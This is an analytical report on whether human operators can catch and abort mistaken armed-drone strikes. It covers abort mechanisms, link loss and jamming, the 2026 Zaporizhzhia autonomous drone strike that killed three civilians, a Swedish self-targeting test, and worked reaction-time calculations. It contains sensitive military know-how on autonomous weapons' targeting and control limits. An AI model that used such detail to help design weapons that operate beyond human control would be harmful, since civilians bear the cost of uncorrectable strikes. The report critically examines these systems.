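# Human Oversight of Drone Targeting: Can Operators Correct Lethal Errors in Time?

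## How a person supervises a drone strike

Human oversight of drone targeting means that a person can approve, refuse or stop an attack by an armed drone, an uncrewed aircraft that either carries weapons or is itself the weapon. Software now does much of the work leading up to a strike. It flies the aircraft, picks out vehicles in the camera picture, tracks them and, on some models, steers the last stretch to the target. Manufacturers and defense ministries usually answer worries about this software by saying that the operator should catch a mistake before it kills the wrong person. How far the operator can do so depends a good deal on the drone, because drones differ in what they leave the person to decide and when.

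### From search to impact

Suppose a drone crew is searching a country road for a truck carrying a rocket launcher. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the attack on a target that turns up outside the day's plan into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In these steps, the force detects something, identifies it, follows it, approves an attack, launches and guides a weapon, and checks the result.

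Detection begins when a sensor picks up a possible target. On small drones in Ukraine, recognition software helps the operator spot targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington think tank, puts the software's average range at about one kilometer in combat and up to two in the best conditions. The operator sees the object on camera and can look closer, look elsewhere or dismiss it. At this stage the Air Force treats the object as a lead that needs more investigation.

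Staff next identify the object, which the Air Force considers crucial to having a valid target. They determine whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is and, if possible, what its crew intends. They use the picture, electronic emissions and transponders that distinguish friend from foe. If doubts remain, they can send another sensor to look. The crew of an armed remotely piloted aircraft can often skip that second look because the aircraft can find and identify the truck in almost one step, then attack without lengthy coordination. This saves time but removes an independent check on the identification.

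Software then keeps the camera on the truck. Steve Gitlin, chief marketing officer of the American drone maker AeroVironment, said in a 2020 interview that the operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there and holds it on the target (quoted in Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*). The vehicle therefore stays put on the operator's screen, but that is no evidence of what the vehicle is. If the truck disappears under trees, a different one could come out on the far side. The Air Force warns that the crew may then have to repeat the identification and perhaps the search.

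Approval can be the longest step. Staff in an operations center estimate the likely harm to civilians, check the strike against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the list of places they may not strike, choose a weapon and obtain permission. The person who gives permission may not be the one watching the video. On a planned mission, the weapon's operator normally has the authority to attack, but for a surprise target, a controller on the ground or in another aircraft may have to clear the operator first.

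At launch, commanders confirm once more that the target is hostile and send the order to the operator, who must receive and understand it. After release, software in the weapon does most of the steering. The operator's control varies more at this step than at any other, from being able to call off the attack to being unable to change anything. During the assessment that follows, staff use sensors to examine the damage and decide whether to strike again. Finding an error at this stage is too late to help the people already hit, but it may prevent a second strike based on the same mistake.

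Some targets are available for only minutes, so staff run several steps of the sequence at once. The Air Force acknowledges that this shorter cycle increases risk because it leaves less time for coordination.

### Four kinds of drone

Remotely piloted drones that carry missiles, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, leave the most tasks to people. A crew on the ground flies the drone, studies the target on video and releases a missile. The drone is separate from the missile and survives the strike, so the crew can keep watching after release. Watching helps only if the crew can still divert the missile, and Bode and Watts note that many traditional missiles, unlike the newer one-way drones, give operators no way to call off the strike.

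Those one-way drones include the loitering munition, which circles an area, then destroys itself by diving onto a target. The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies by itself to a holding area and waits. An operator directs it toward the target area, picks a target on the video feed and orders the attack, and the Harop tracks the target and dives. Bode and Watts count four points at which the operator can exercise control: choosing the area, altering the flight path, inspecting the target before authorizing the attack, and calling off the drone if the situation on the ground changes. According to the manufacturer, the operator can abort a dive and attack again with the same munition. Most loitering munitions come with similar promises of human approval and an abort function. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 24 models, caution that it is impossible to establish from public sources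 how troops actually operate them.

With terminal guidance, software steers a drone through the last part of its flight to the target. The typical carrier is a cheap first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching live video from its nose. With the TFL-1, a Ukrainian add-on unit, the operator marks the target, the onboard camera confirms a visual lock, and the guidance computer takes over for the final run, according to Defence Matters. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* reports that this run covers the last 400 to 500 meters and continues even if the radio link fails. CSIS reports that self-navigating drones hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, against 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones. Such figures come largely from people with an interest in the results. CSIS drew on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and the makers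 of the TFL-1 have published no independent tests to support their claim of two to four times as many hits.

The gains from terminal guidance may be smaller than advertised, but they are greatest when jamming or terrain has cut the link between the drone and its operator. This matters for oversight because, without the link, the operator who chose the target can no longer see it or call off the strike.

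Some long-range drones switch from operator to onboard control earlier. Ukraine's defense ministry told Euromaidan Press that operators fly these drones until they reach a designated grid square, where onboard systems take over both navigation and targeting (*How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). Whether such a drone belongs with the FPV drones or in the next group depends on whether a person has already designated the object it will hit.

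In the remaining arrangement nobody has. The drone receives an area and a description, and the software finds something that fits. The Harpy, an older relative of the Harop, has worked on this principle since the 1990s: it circles and listens for radar signals in preset frequency bands, then homes in on one. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can break off automatically and resume circling, so a kind of abort exists, but the machine performs it and the operator does not. (A later version added a data link.)

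On July 6, 2026, about six Russian drones flew toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no radio link to their operators. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that one of them chose its own target on the way in, most likely propane tanks of a kind its makers had trained it to recognize. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* gives much the same account, but both articles relay a single New York Times investigation, so they do not corroborate each other. The case for autonomy rests on the wreckage, in which Ukrainian examiners found cheap Nvidia minicomputers, unencrypted code that listed the kinds of object to attack, and no antennas for reaching an operator. This is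 decent evidence of how the drones worked, but weaker evidence of what this one was aiming at when it crashed.

Evidence for an earlier Ukrainian trial is weaker. The drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi claimed in 2026 that, about two years earlier, ten quadcopters with no link to any operator had hunted Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that nobody has released video and that the claim rests on a later inspection of the area by piloted drones. A Ukrainian officer told reporters that his regiment does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator.

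A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Unlike the other systems, it does not fire weapons. Ukraine's Avengers platform scans drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief; people then validate the targets and assign weapons. A mistake by such a system harms someone only if a person approves the target, and the weapon used may be a Reaper, an FPV drone or an artillery shell with little or no software.

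### Approval and veto

Military and campaign writing sorts these arrangements by the human's place in "the loop," meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. A human is in the loop when the system may attack only after a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. A human is out of the loop when the system selects and attacks targets and no person can step in after activation. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes similar definitions from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, dating from 2012.

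Approval and veto lead to different results when the operator does nothing, whether because of distraction, doubt, or jamming. If the system needs approval, the drone doesn't fire, and at worst a target gets away. If the operator has only a veto, the attack goes ahead even if it is a mistake. Supervisors of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor have only a veto, since it destroys incoming drones without a human decision on each one. The Cipher Brief article defends this by arguing that waiting for approvals during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. This is a good argument for shooting down drones, where a false alarm usually destroys a machine, but a weaker one for attacking targets on the ground, where a mistake can kill people.

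A person's approval of a strike reflects only what they knew when they gave it. The Harop's design addresses this by letting an operator veto the strike after approval. Once an FPV drone loses its link, its operator can no longer veto the strike.

Academics who campaign for limits on autonomous weapons use a finer scale. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), submitted to the United Nations expert group on such weapons, presents a five-level version and calls level 1 the ideal.

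| Level | The program | The person | Human Rights Watch's terms | Bode and Watts's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In the loop | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop | In the loop |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | In the loop | On the loop |
| 4 | Selects a target | Has restricted time to veto | On the loop | On the loop |
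| 5 | Selects a target and starts the attack | Has no part | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |

The disagreement over level 3 can confuse readers, because one writer may call a system "in the loop" while another calls it "on the loop". Bode and Watts give no reason for putting level 3 on the loop. One possible reason is that a person who only confirms the machine's choice may do less thinking than one who starts from the scene. But their grouping combines a system that attacks only if a person approves with one that attacks unless a person stops it, and that distinction is worth keeping when the question is wrongful deaths.

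Level 4 also has two versions. Sharkey's version specifies that the human's time is restricted. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reworded the level so that the program selects and engages targets while a supervising human keeps the power to override it and abort the attack. Their version omits the time restriction, although whether the supervisor can use that power depends on how much time they have.

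DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer, would abandon the "loop" terms altogether because the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes that decision, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The Zaporizhzhia attack supports his objection. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses a label that fits the final approach, but people had picked the petrol station and launched the drones at it. DiNapoli is also right that the terms set no minimum quality for the human's contribution. They are still useful for one narrow purpose, describing what the weapon does if nobody intervenes.

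### What there is to correct

An operator can see some mistakes before approving an attack. The software may have marked the wrong object, such as a truck full of pipes, and a careful look at the video may be enough to reject it. A wrong identity is harder to catch, because the video shows the object correctly but leaves out the context. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle seems hostile to anyone who can't see the wolf hunting his goats, and a camera locked on the man will not show the wolf.

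An operator may not be able to tell from the screen that information is outdated. If a headquarters moved out of a building last week and a family moved in, the building looks the same, so someone with newer intelligence has to reach the operator to correct the error.

Other errors arise after the operator approves the strike, and only a later abort can prevent them, however careful the approval was. Civilians may walk into the area during the drone's approach. A soldier may surrender, after which attacking him is unlawful. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up. In such fighting, a surrender may be visible only through a drone's camera.

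To prevent the death, the operator therefore needs a working way to stop the attack and enough time to use it, and must notice the error and act on it. At Zaporizhzhia there was no link, so even an alert supervisor could not have stopped the attack after launch. An Octopus crew may have a working link and still be too slow if the interceptor fires within a fraction of a second.

An operator can fail to catch an error even with a perfect link and minutes to spare. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. Another is complacency, which means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Nothing happens without approval from the analyst reviewing Avengers' proposals, but the analyst may still approve a target that a fresh look at the video would have ruled out.

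## Stopping an attack after launch

To stop a drone attack, an operator needs a command that the drone will accept, a radio link to carry it, and a drone that can still turn away when the command arrives. When the operator presses the abort button, the control station transmits a signal to the drone's receiver, either directly or through a relay aircraft or satellite. The flight computer then cancels the attack, and the rotors or control surfaces steer the drone onto another path. If any of these steps fails, the attack continues.

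The link has to work in both directions because the drone sends video to the operator and the operator sends commands back. On many models, video and commands travel over separate radio channels, so one can fail without the other. If only the video fails, the operator can still order an abort but can't see whether one is needed. Losing only the command channel leaves the operator able to watch a mistaken strike but unable to stop it.

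The last abort point is the latest moment at which a stop command can still prevent the harm. It always comes before impact, and the interval depends on the weapon's speed, how sharply it can turn, and latency, the delay between a command and its execution. It also depends on the surroundings, because a weapon carrying explosives has to come down somewhere. Almost any turn is enough over open fields, but in a city a weapon diverted from one house may hit another.

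### What the operator can still cancel

After launch, a Reaper crew's options for stopping a strike depend on how the missile finds its target. The Hellfire, the missile most associated with the Reaper, homes in on the reflection of a laser that someone, often the drone's crew, keeps pointed at the target. It has no radio receiver for an abort command, but the crew can move the laser onto empty ground, and the missile will follow if it still has enough height and distance to turn. Switching the laser off is riskier because a missile with nothing to follow could land anywhere near its last path. The warhead still explodes either way, so a careful crew picks the empty ground before firing.

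The Reaper can also drop bombs that steer by satellite navigation to coordinates loaded in advance. Moving a laser does not change their course. Unless the bomb has its own radio link, the crew cannot abort the attack after release.

Loitering munitions give the operator more time to change course because they fly more slowly than missiles and send back video during the attack. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" feature for its Switchblade that lets the operator cancel an attack, after which the munition pulls away and can attack again later. The Harop's maker makes a similar claim. If the link holds, the operator may be able to abort such a weapon's attack until late in the dive. After a wave-off, the munition still has a limited supply of battery power or fuel. Some models can land and fly again, while others have to crash or blow themselves up, and the operator needs a safe place for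 either.

Public evidence for abort functions comes mostly from the people who sell or buy the weapons. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), which Watts and Bode compiled to accompany their report, draws on manufacturers' brochures and fact sheets and on defense ministries' press releases, among other open sources. Such documents are good evidence that a manufacturer offers an abort function, but poor evidence of how late in a dive it works or how often it works near a jammer. Manufacturers have much less reason to publicize the function's failures than to advertise it.

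On an FPV drone with terminal guidance, the pilot can turn the drone away until the guidance software takes over. After that, the pilot can abort only if the radio link still works and the guidance unit lets the pilot take back control. The TFL-1 continues its attack if the link fails, so its pilot can count on being able to abort only until the guided run begins.

| Arrangement | How a person stops the attack | Last abort point | Effect of a lost link |
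|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone with a laser-guided missile | Moves the laser to empty ground | While the missile can still turn | The crew can no longer move the laser |
| Piloted drone with a satellite-guided bomb that has no link | Does not release the bomb | Release | None after release |
| Loitering munition with an operator | Orders a wave-off | Late in the dive, if the link holds | Depends on the preset default |
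| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Turns away or takes back control | Start of the guided run, or later if the link holds | The TFL-1 continues to the target |
| Drone that selects its own target and has no link | Does not launch it | Launch | There is no link to lose |
| Decision-support system | Rejects the target or cancels the order | Depends on the weapon | Depends on the weapon |

### Why jamming favors terminal guidance

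A radio-controlled drone is most likely to lose its link near the target. As it descends, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot's antenna, and it gets closer to any jammers the enemy has placed around valuable targets. The pilot's video therefore tends to break up in the last seconds, when steering matters most. Terminal guidance solves this by having the drone steer itself. CSIS reported large gains in hit rate, which explain why armies want it.

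The same reasoning applies to software that finds and identifies targets. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* profiles a Swedish start-up, founded by Uppsala University researchers, that shrinks image-recognition models to fit on a drone's own computer. According to the article, a drone that depends on a central server is useless once jamming cuts it off, and central computing sites have become riskier since attackers destroyed large data centers in the conflict between the United States and Iran.

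Ukrainian commanders also want to protect drone pilots, who have become prime targets. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, wanted to remove operators from the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous. A pilot in a distant city is safer, perhaps calmer, and can still abort an attack as long as the longer link holds, but a fully autonomous drone may have no pilot to intervene.

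Operators can keep the ability to abort an attack despite jamming. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers can't disrupt. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn away as long as the drone can still physically avoid it. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it won't suit every mission. Still, a military that chooses terminal guidance without a link is making a trade-off between range, cost and control, and could have chosen differently.

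Terminal guidance also lets one person attack several targets at once. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* describes a demonstration in Florida in which a single operator assigned objectives and authorized lethal force against three targets, while Auterion's software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. A human still approves the strikes, but that person may have three last abort points to watch at nearly the same time.

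### What the drone does when the link fails

Someone has to decide before the flight what the drone will do if it loses contact with its operator. It can continue, circle, return or destroy itself.

Having the drone return is the safest choice for people near the target, and it suits reusable aircraft. A Reaper that loses its satellite link, for example, flies a route its crew programmed in advance and does not fire. Returning is less suitable for a munition that can't land, because it brings a live warhead back to the troops who launched it.

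If a munition circles after losing its link and the link comes back, the operator can look again and then approve or call off the attack. But the munition will eventually run out of power, so it needs another default for when that happens. It could self-destruct, which would end the attack but put anyone underneath at some risk.

A drone that continues after losing its radio signal may keep flying toward a target that a person has already picked, as an FPV drone with a locked target does, or it may carry on with the whole mission, including the search for something to attack. In the first case, a person has at least looked at the target, and the danger is that the scene has changed since. In the second, losing the signal turns a supervised weapon into one that selects and attacks targets without human oversight, although nobody decided at that moment that it should.

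A weapon's default setting determines whether it continues or aborts an attack when it loses its link to the operator. For example, an operator approves a loitering munition's strike on a truck. During the dive, a bus pulls up alongside and the operator orders an abort, but a jammer blocks the signal. The people on the bus live if the munition is set to break off without a link, but they may die if it is set to continue, even though the operator responded correctly and in time. The control station's log would show a timely abort command in either case.

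Militaries have a strong reason to make drones continue an attack after losing their link to the operator. If a drone breaks off whenever it loses its link, the defender can stop every attack by switching on a jammer. This argument is much stronger for a tank in an open field than for a vehicle on a city street, where a lot can change between target lock and impact. A military has no technical need to use the same default in both places.

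### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 needed no such default because they had no link to lose. The city lies about 14 kilometers from the front. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was already using AI-guided Molniya drones there and that conventional detectors might give no early warning of them. Many such detectors detect a drone's radio traffic. The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone.

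*Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Antena 3's Romanian version of the New York Times investigation, gives the fullest account. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and let the software choose the exact target there, probably the propane tanks. Developers can train such software on thousands of images to recognize a category of object.

The drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded against the wall before reaching the tanks. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, tried to run as the drone came toward her and died after reaching the hospital, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The blast also killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

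The New York Times reported on August 24 that Ukrainian drone experts, military commanders and a forensic team had concluded that software guided the attack. Some parts of their case are stronger than others.

The best-supported claim is that nobody could have called the drone off. The examiners found no antenna for contact with an operator. The region's military governor, the commander of the city's air defenses and an air-defense crew on duty that day described a group of about six drones, and officials said that none of the drones was transmitting. All these witnesses are on one side of the war, but they had different vantage points and their accounts fit the physical evidence. The last chance to abort the attack was therefore at launch, and nobody in Russia could have protected a person who walked up to the petrol station after that.

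A missing antenna does not show that the drone chose its own target. Antena 3 points out that a drone could follow a programmed route with the kind of algorithm airliner autopilots have used for decades, but argues that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia computer. However, the computer also held images of the terrain, which let the drone stay on course by recognizing landmarks. A drone that only navigated by camera might well carry a similar computer.

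The main evidence is therefore the unencrypted code and its list of targets, which Ukrainian officials say included propane tanks. If their description is correct, the code is close to conclusive evidence about the design, but readers have only the officials' word for what it contains. Nvidia confirmed only the hardware, recognizing its Jetson Orin in the newspaper's photographs. The Jetson Orin is a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia sells it to students and developers, though not in Russia.

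It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an English summary of the investigation, attributes the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck the city, but notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Officials showed the reporters two other drones, which had failed to explode. The Insider says that the computers were found in the wreckage of other drones. Applying the findings from those drones to the one that killed the three people is an inference, though a reasonable one, since they share a model, a city and a pattern of attack in waves.

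Secondhand reports tended to omit this caution. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita makes her statement conditional on the findings being confirmed, while The Insider gives it without the condition. Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas since May, and Ukrainian air-defense experts say tests of self-targeting on another model, the V2U, began a few months before that. An earlier death could easily have gone undocumented, because a drone that explodes properly leaves little for an examiner to analyze.

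An abort button protects civilians only from attacks that the operator wants to stop. With a working link and a camera view, an alert operator might have seen the wall coming and pulled up, but that might not have saved the three. The operators had sent the drone to a petrol station, and local air-defense officials say Russia's tests in the city were aimed at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centers. An operator who avoided the wall might have flown on to the tanks and killed the people standing near them.

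### A standby pilot in Sweden

Half a year earlier, in January 2026, a drone in Sweden had also chosen and struck a target, but with a pilot ready to take over. The test was part of ALMA, a project led by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap loitering munition. The Uppsala start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the recognition software, with support from a NATO program for new defense technology.

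People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. The drone then searched the area, found several possible targets and ranked an armored engineering vehicle highest, then flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, which leaves at most about two minutes for everything after the search. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone kept a continuous link to a standby pilot, who did not intervene.

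This test differed from the Zaporizhzhia strike because the link and the pilot kept a human on the loop, which nobody was in Zaporizhzhia. The hardware does not explain the difference. In a separate demonstration that Scaleout described in February, its software ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, from the same product family as the computers in the Russian drones. The Swedish drone also picked one object from several without human approval.

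It is hard to judge how useful that pilot was, because the software made no mistake that needed correcting. The test took place on a range, where the pilot presumably knew which vehicle the drone was supposed to hit and had no civilians to worry about. It therefore provides no evidence that a pilot could catch a wrong choice in the two minutes available. The last chance to abort also depends on the method of attack. If a drone drops its explosive, that chance ends at release unless someone can steer the explosive afterward. An operator can call off a diving munition later in the attack.

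Scaleout also advertises that the drone could have finished the mission without any communication, which it presents as a strength against electronic warfare. An army that bought the system could fly it with a standby pilot in peacetime exercises, then find in combat that jamming had cut the pilot off. The software would behave the same way in both cases. Nobody has ordered the weapon yet, so what it does by default when it loses its link may still be undecided.

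In a later Scaleout demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, engineers degraded and then cut the connection to one of two computers on the ground. The isolated computer kept detecting objects at full speed and stored the results. When the connection returned, it sent critical alerts near the front of the queue. This design is sensible for surveillance because no results are lost, but on an armed drone, a warning about a doubtful target could reach the operator after the strike.

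### Interceptors and the case for autonomy

The best argument for letting a machine attack without human approval for each attack comes from air defense. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor needs no approval for each intercept and works under rules that people set beforehand. The article gives little detail about what an Octopus crew can see or cancel, so it is better evidence for the idea than for how soldiers use the interceptor.

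During a mass attack, some drones get closer to a power plant or an apartment block while operators wait for approval, so delay can also kill people. The U.S. Defense Department accepts this reasoning in its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which allows systems to select and engage targets under human supervision for urgent defense, especially to protect bases and vehicles against mass attacks.

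Few other things with the size and speed of an attack drone should be flying in the same airspace, which makes a mistaken intercept less likely. The people who set the rules can reduce the risk further by limiting the area and hours in which the system is active, or by switching it off when friendly aircraft are due. This kind of supervision doesn't require fast reactions, but the rules have to be right, because a crew that notices a helicopter in the wrong place may not have time to save it. The rules also have to account for wreckage, which can fall on a neighborhood even when the intercept is correct.

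Ground attack is seldom as urgent as defense, since waiting another minute to hit a truck will rarely lead to a death, and streets are full of things that resemble targets. The Cipher Brief recommends human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and supervised autonomy for fast defense. Ukraine has nevertheless tested drones that choose their own ground targets in occupied Crimea. Fedorov said that they targeted fuel depots and military equipment and that no civilians died, but this account rests on his own statement.

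Some experts argue that militaries should be obliged to put AI in their weapons. According to Antena 3 and Rzeczpospolita, they reason that an artillery shell or unguided bomb falls on whatever is there, while a drone with a camera can assess the scene moments before impact. The comparison is fair, since nobody can recall a shell either, and shells have killed a great many civilians. Human rights groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross reply that software may be unable to tell a civilian from a fighter and that a person should take part in the decision.

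The drone is safer than the shell only if its software can call off an attack. Under the definition in IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), a lethal autonomous weapon must be able to abort an engagement by itself, for example because of civilian casualties. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia also carried cameras, but the code that the Ukrainian examiners describe was a list of targets, and no published account mentions an instruction to break off if people were standing beside a target.

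## How many seconds the operator has and needs

Once a munition is diving, the operator has only the seconds between the error becoming visible and the impact. The radio link and the drone's turn use up some of those seconds, so even an abort command that works perfectly can arrive too late. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, as including the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". They don't put a number on "adequate", and no single number would fit every drone, but one can work out the time needed for a given drone and attack by adding up how long each step takes.

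### Adding up a correction

A correction succeeds only if:

*video delay + noticing + judging + deciding + acting + command delay + turning away ≤ time from the error becoming visible to impact*

Noticing ends when the operator sees that something is wrong. Judging means working out what is wrong, for instance that the figure beside the truck is a child. Turning away ends when the drone is far enough off its path to spare the people below.

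Suppose, for illustration, that a munition is 600 meters from its target and dives at a steady 40 meters per second. It will hit in 15 seconds.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Video reaches the screen | 0.5 |
| Operator notices something wrong | 2 |
| Operator judges what it is | 3 |
| Operator decides to abort | 2 |
| Operator presses the button | 1 |
| Command reaches the drone | 0.5 |
| Drone turns away | 2 |
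| Total | 11 |

The operator needs 11 seconds to divert the munition, which makes the break-even distance 440 meters. If a pedestrian is in view when the dive begins, the operator can spare them with 4 seconds left. If the pedestrian steps out of a doorway 8 seconds before impact, the operator is 3 seconds short and the pedestrian dies. For a munition diving twice as fast, the break-even distance would be 880 meters, even if it could turn away just as quickly.

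The command and the turn together take 2.5 seconds, so the last abort point lies 100 meters from the target. The operator will misjudge this point slightly, because the picture is half a second old and still shows the target from 120 meters when the drone is at 100.

The sum assumes that operators finish each step before starting the next, which they may not do. An operator who was uneasy about a target before the dive has already done part of the judging and may need only a glance to confirm it. The table also leaves out the extra step for operators who have to ask a supervisor before aborting.

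An error also becomes visible later than it occurs, sometimes much later. A small munition might plausibly carry a camera 640 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view. At the break-even distance, each pixel covers almost half a meter, and a standing adult is about four pixels tall. The operator might see that somebody is there but could not tell a rifle from a shovel until the munition was much closer, probably past the last abort point. A Reaper crew with a zoom lens can resolve such details before firing. The operator of a cheap munition with a fixed lens may discover a mistaken identity too late for any reaction to help.

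### Link delays and flight times

Over a short radio link, nearly all the delay comes from the equipment that captures, compresses and displays the picture. FPV pilots generally fly with a video delay well under a tenth of a second, since they could hardly steer through a window otherwise. Half a second is therefore a pessimistic figure for them.

Controlling a drone by satellite uses up some of the time an operator has to correct an error. A geostationary satellite orbits almost 36,000 kilometers up, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to it and back down. Sending video to the operator and a command back to the drone therefore takes about half a second, plus any delay from the equipment. Common estimates for the Reaper's full round trip range from one to two seconds, which is why crews near the runway use a direct radio link to land it.

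Information on a map can be older than the video. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from an American advocacy group, cites research on combat identification in which delays of roughly ten seconds in updating positions made people significantly worse at telling friend from foe. The research concerned outdated positions, not slow decisions, so ARI misreads it by treating ten seconds as the longest it is worth waiting for a person to decide. The ten seconds are a delay in the operator's information, like the video delay, and would use up most of the 15 seconds available in the example.

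If someone other than the operator learns that a target is wrong, passing on the message takes additional time. In simulator tests with the Reaper, up to a minute passed between an air traffic controller deciding on a change of course and the aircraft starting to turn. Those exchanges were routine, and people talk faster in an emergency, but an intelligence analyst who learns during the drone's dive that a family has moved into the building still has little chance of getting a correction to the drone in time.

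The crew can correct an error after launch only if these delays fit within the missile's flight time. A Hellfire missile that averages 300 meters per second, close to the speed of sound, covers 6 kilometers in 20 seconds. Again using illustrative numbers, if the delay is one second in each direction, the crew takes the same 8 seconds from noticing the error to pressing the button, and the missile takes 5 seconds to follow the laser to empty ground, then the correction takes 15 seconds. The crew can therefore correct only an error that appears in the first 5 seconds after launch. If they fire from 4 kilometers, the flight lasts about 13 seconds and they cannot correct any error that appears after launch.

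An FPV drone is slower but starts closer to the target. At 100 kilometers per hour, it covers the last 400 to 500 meters, which the TFL-1 flies by itself, in 14 to 18 seconds. This gives the pilot about as much time to intervene as the dive in the example, provided that the link holds and the pilot can take back control. At the same speed, a drone covers the roughly one-kilometer range of Ukrainian recognition software in about 36 seconds. The crew has that long to choose a target and, if necessary, reconsider that choice.

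Heavy vehicles can take so long to respond to a command that the operator loses most of the available margin. ASHWG, an aviation working group, quotes American accident investigators on Asiana Flight 214, the airliner that hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013. They concluded that even with a low-speed warning about 11 seconds before impact, the crew would have needed more time. The pilots were in the cockpit, so no radio link delayed their commands.

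### How fast drivers take back control

There is little direct research on how long people need to check a machine's choice of target. ARI acknowledges this and relies instead on a large civilian literature about drivers who retake control from an automated car. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads or watches a film while the car drives itself, until an alarm warns of a hazard such as two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. The response time is measured from the alarm until the volunteer brakes, steers or presses a button.

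Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

That countdown points to a pattern in the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study and found that drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with a large time budget than with a small one. They suggest that people with time to spare use it to check the mirrors and settle into the seat. The time a person needs therefore depends partly on the time available, and a drone operator with 8 seconds would probably hurry. But in several of the studies, drivers who had little time reacted quickly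 and hazardously, for example by braking violently.

Two other effects were about as large. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, and drivers reacted a second faster in their second takeover than in their first. Since most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, the averages may understate how long a driver, or an operator, needs to respond to their first rare failure.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculated a much shorter average, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Much of the difference may come from the drivers, because manufacturers tend to employ test drivers who are paid to watch the road. Non-urgent takeovers have taken from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

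Touching the controls only starts a correction. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, drivers usually acted within two to four seconds, yet the experimenters recommended giving them 5 to 15 seconds. One team tested time allowances of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Its drivers averaged no more than about 3.5 seconds with any of them, but the team still recommended 15.

The extra seconds matter because danger can keep rising after a person takes control, as recordings from public roads show. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When the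 driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the takeover. A diving munition likewise keeps closing on its target while it turns.

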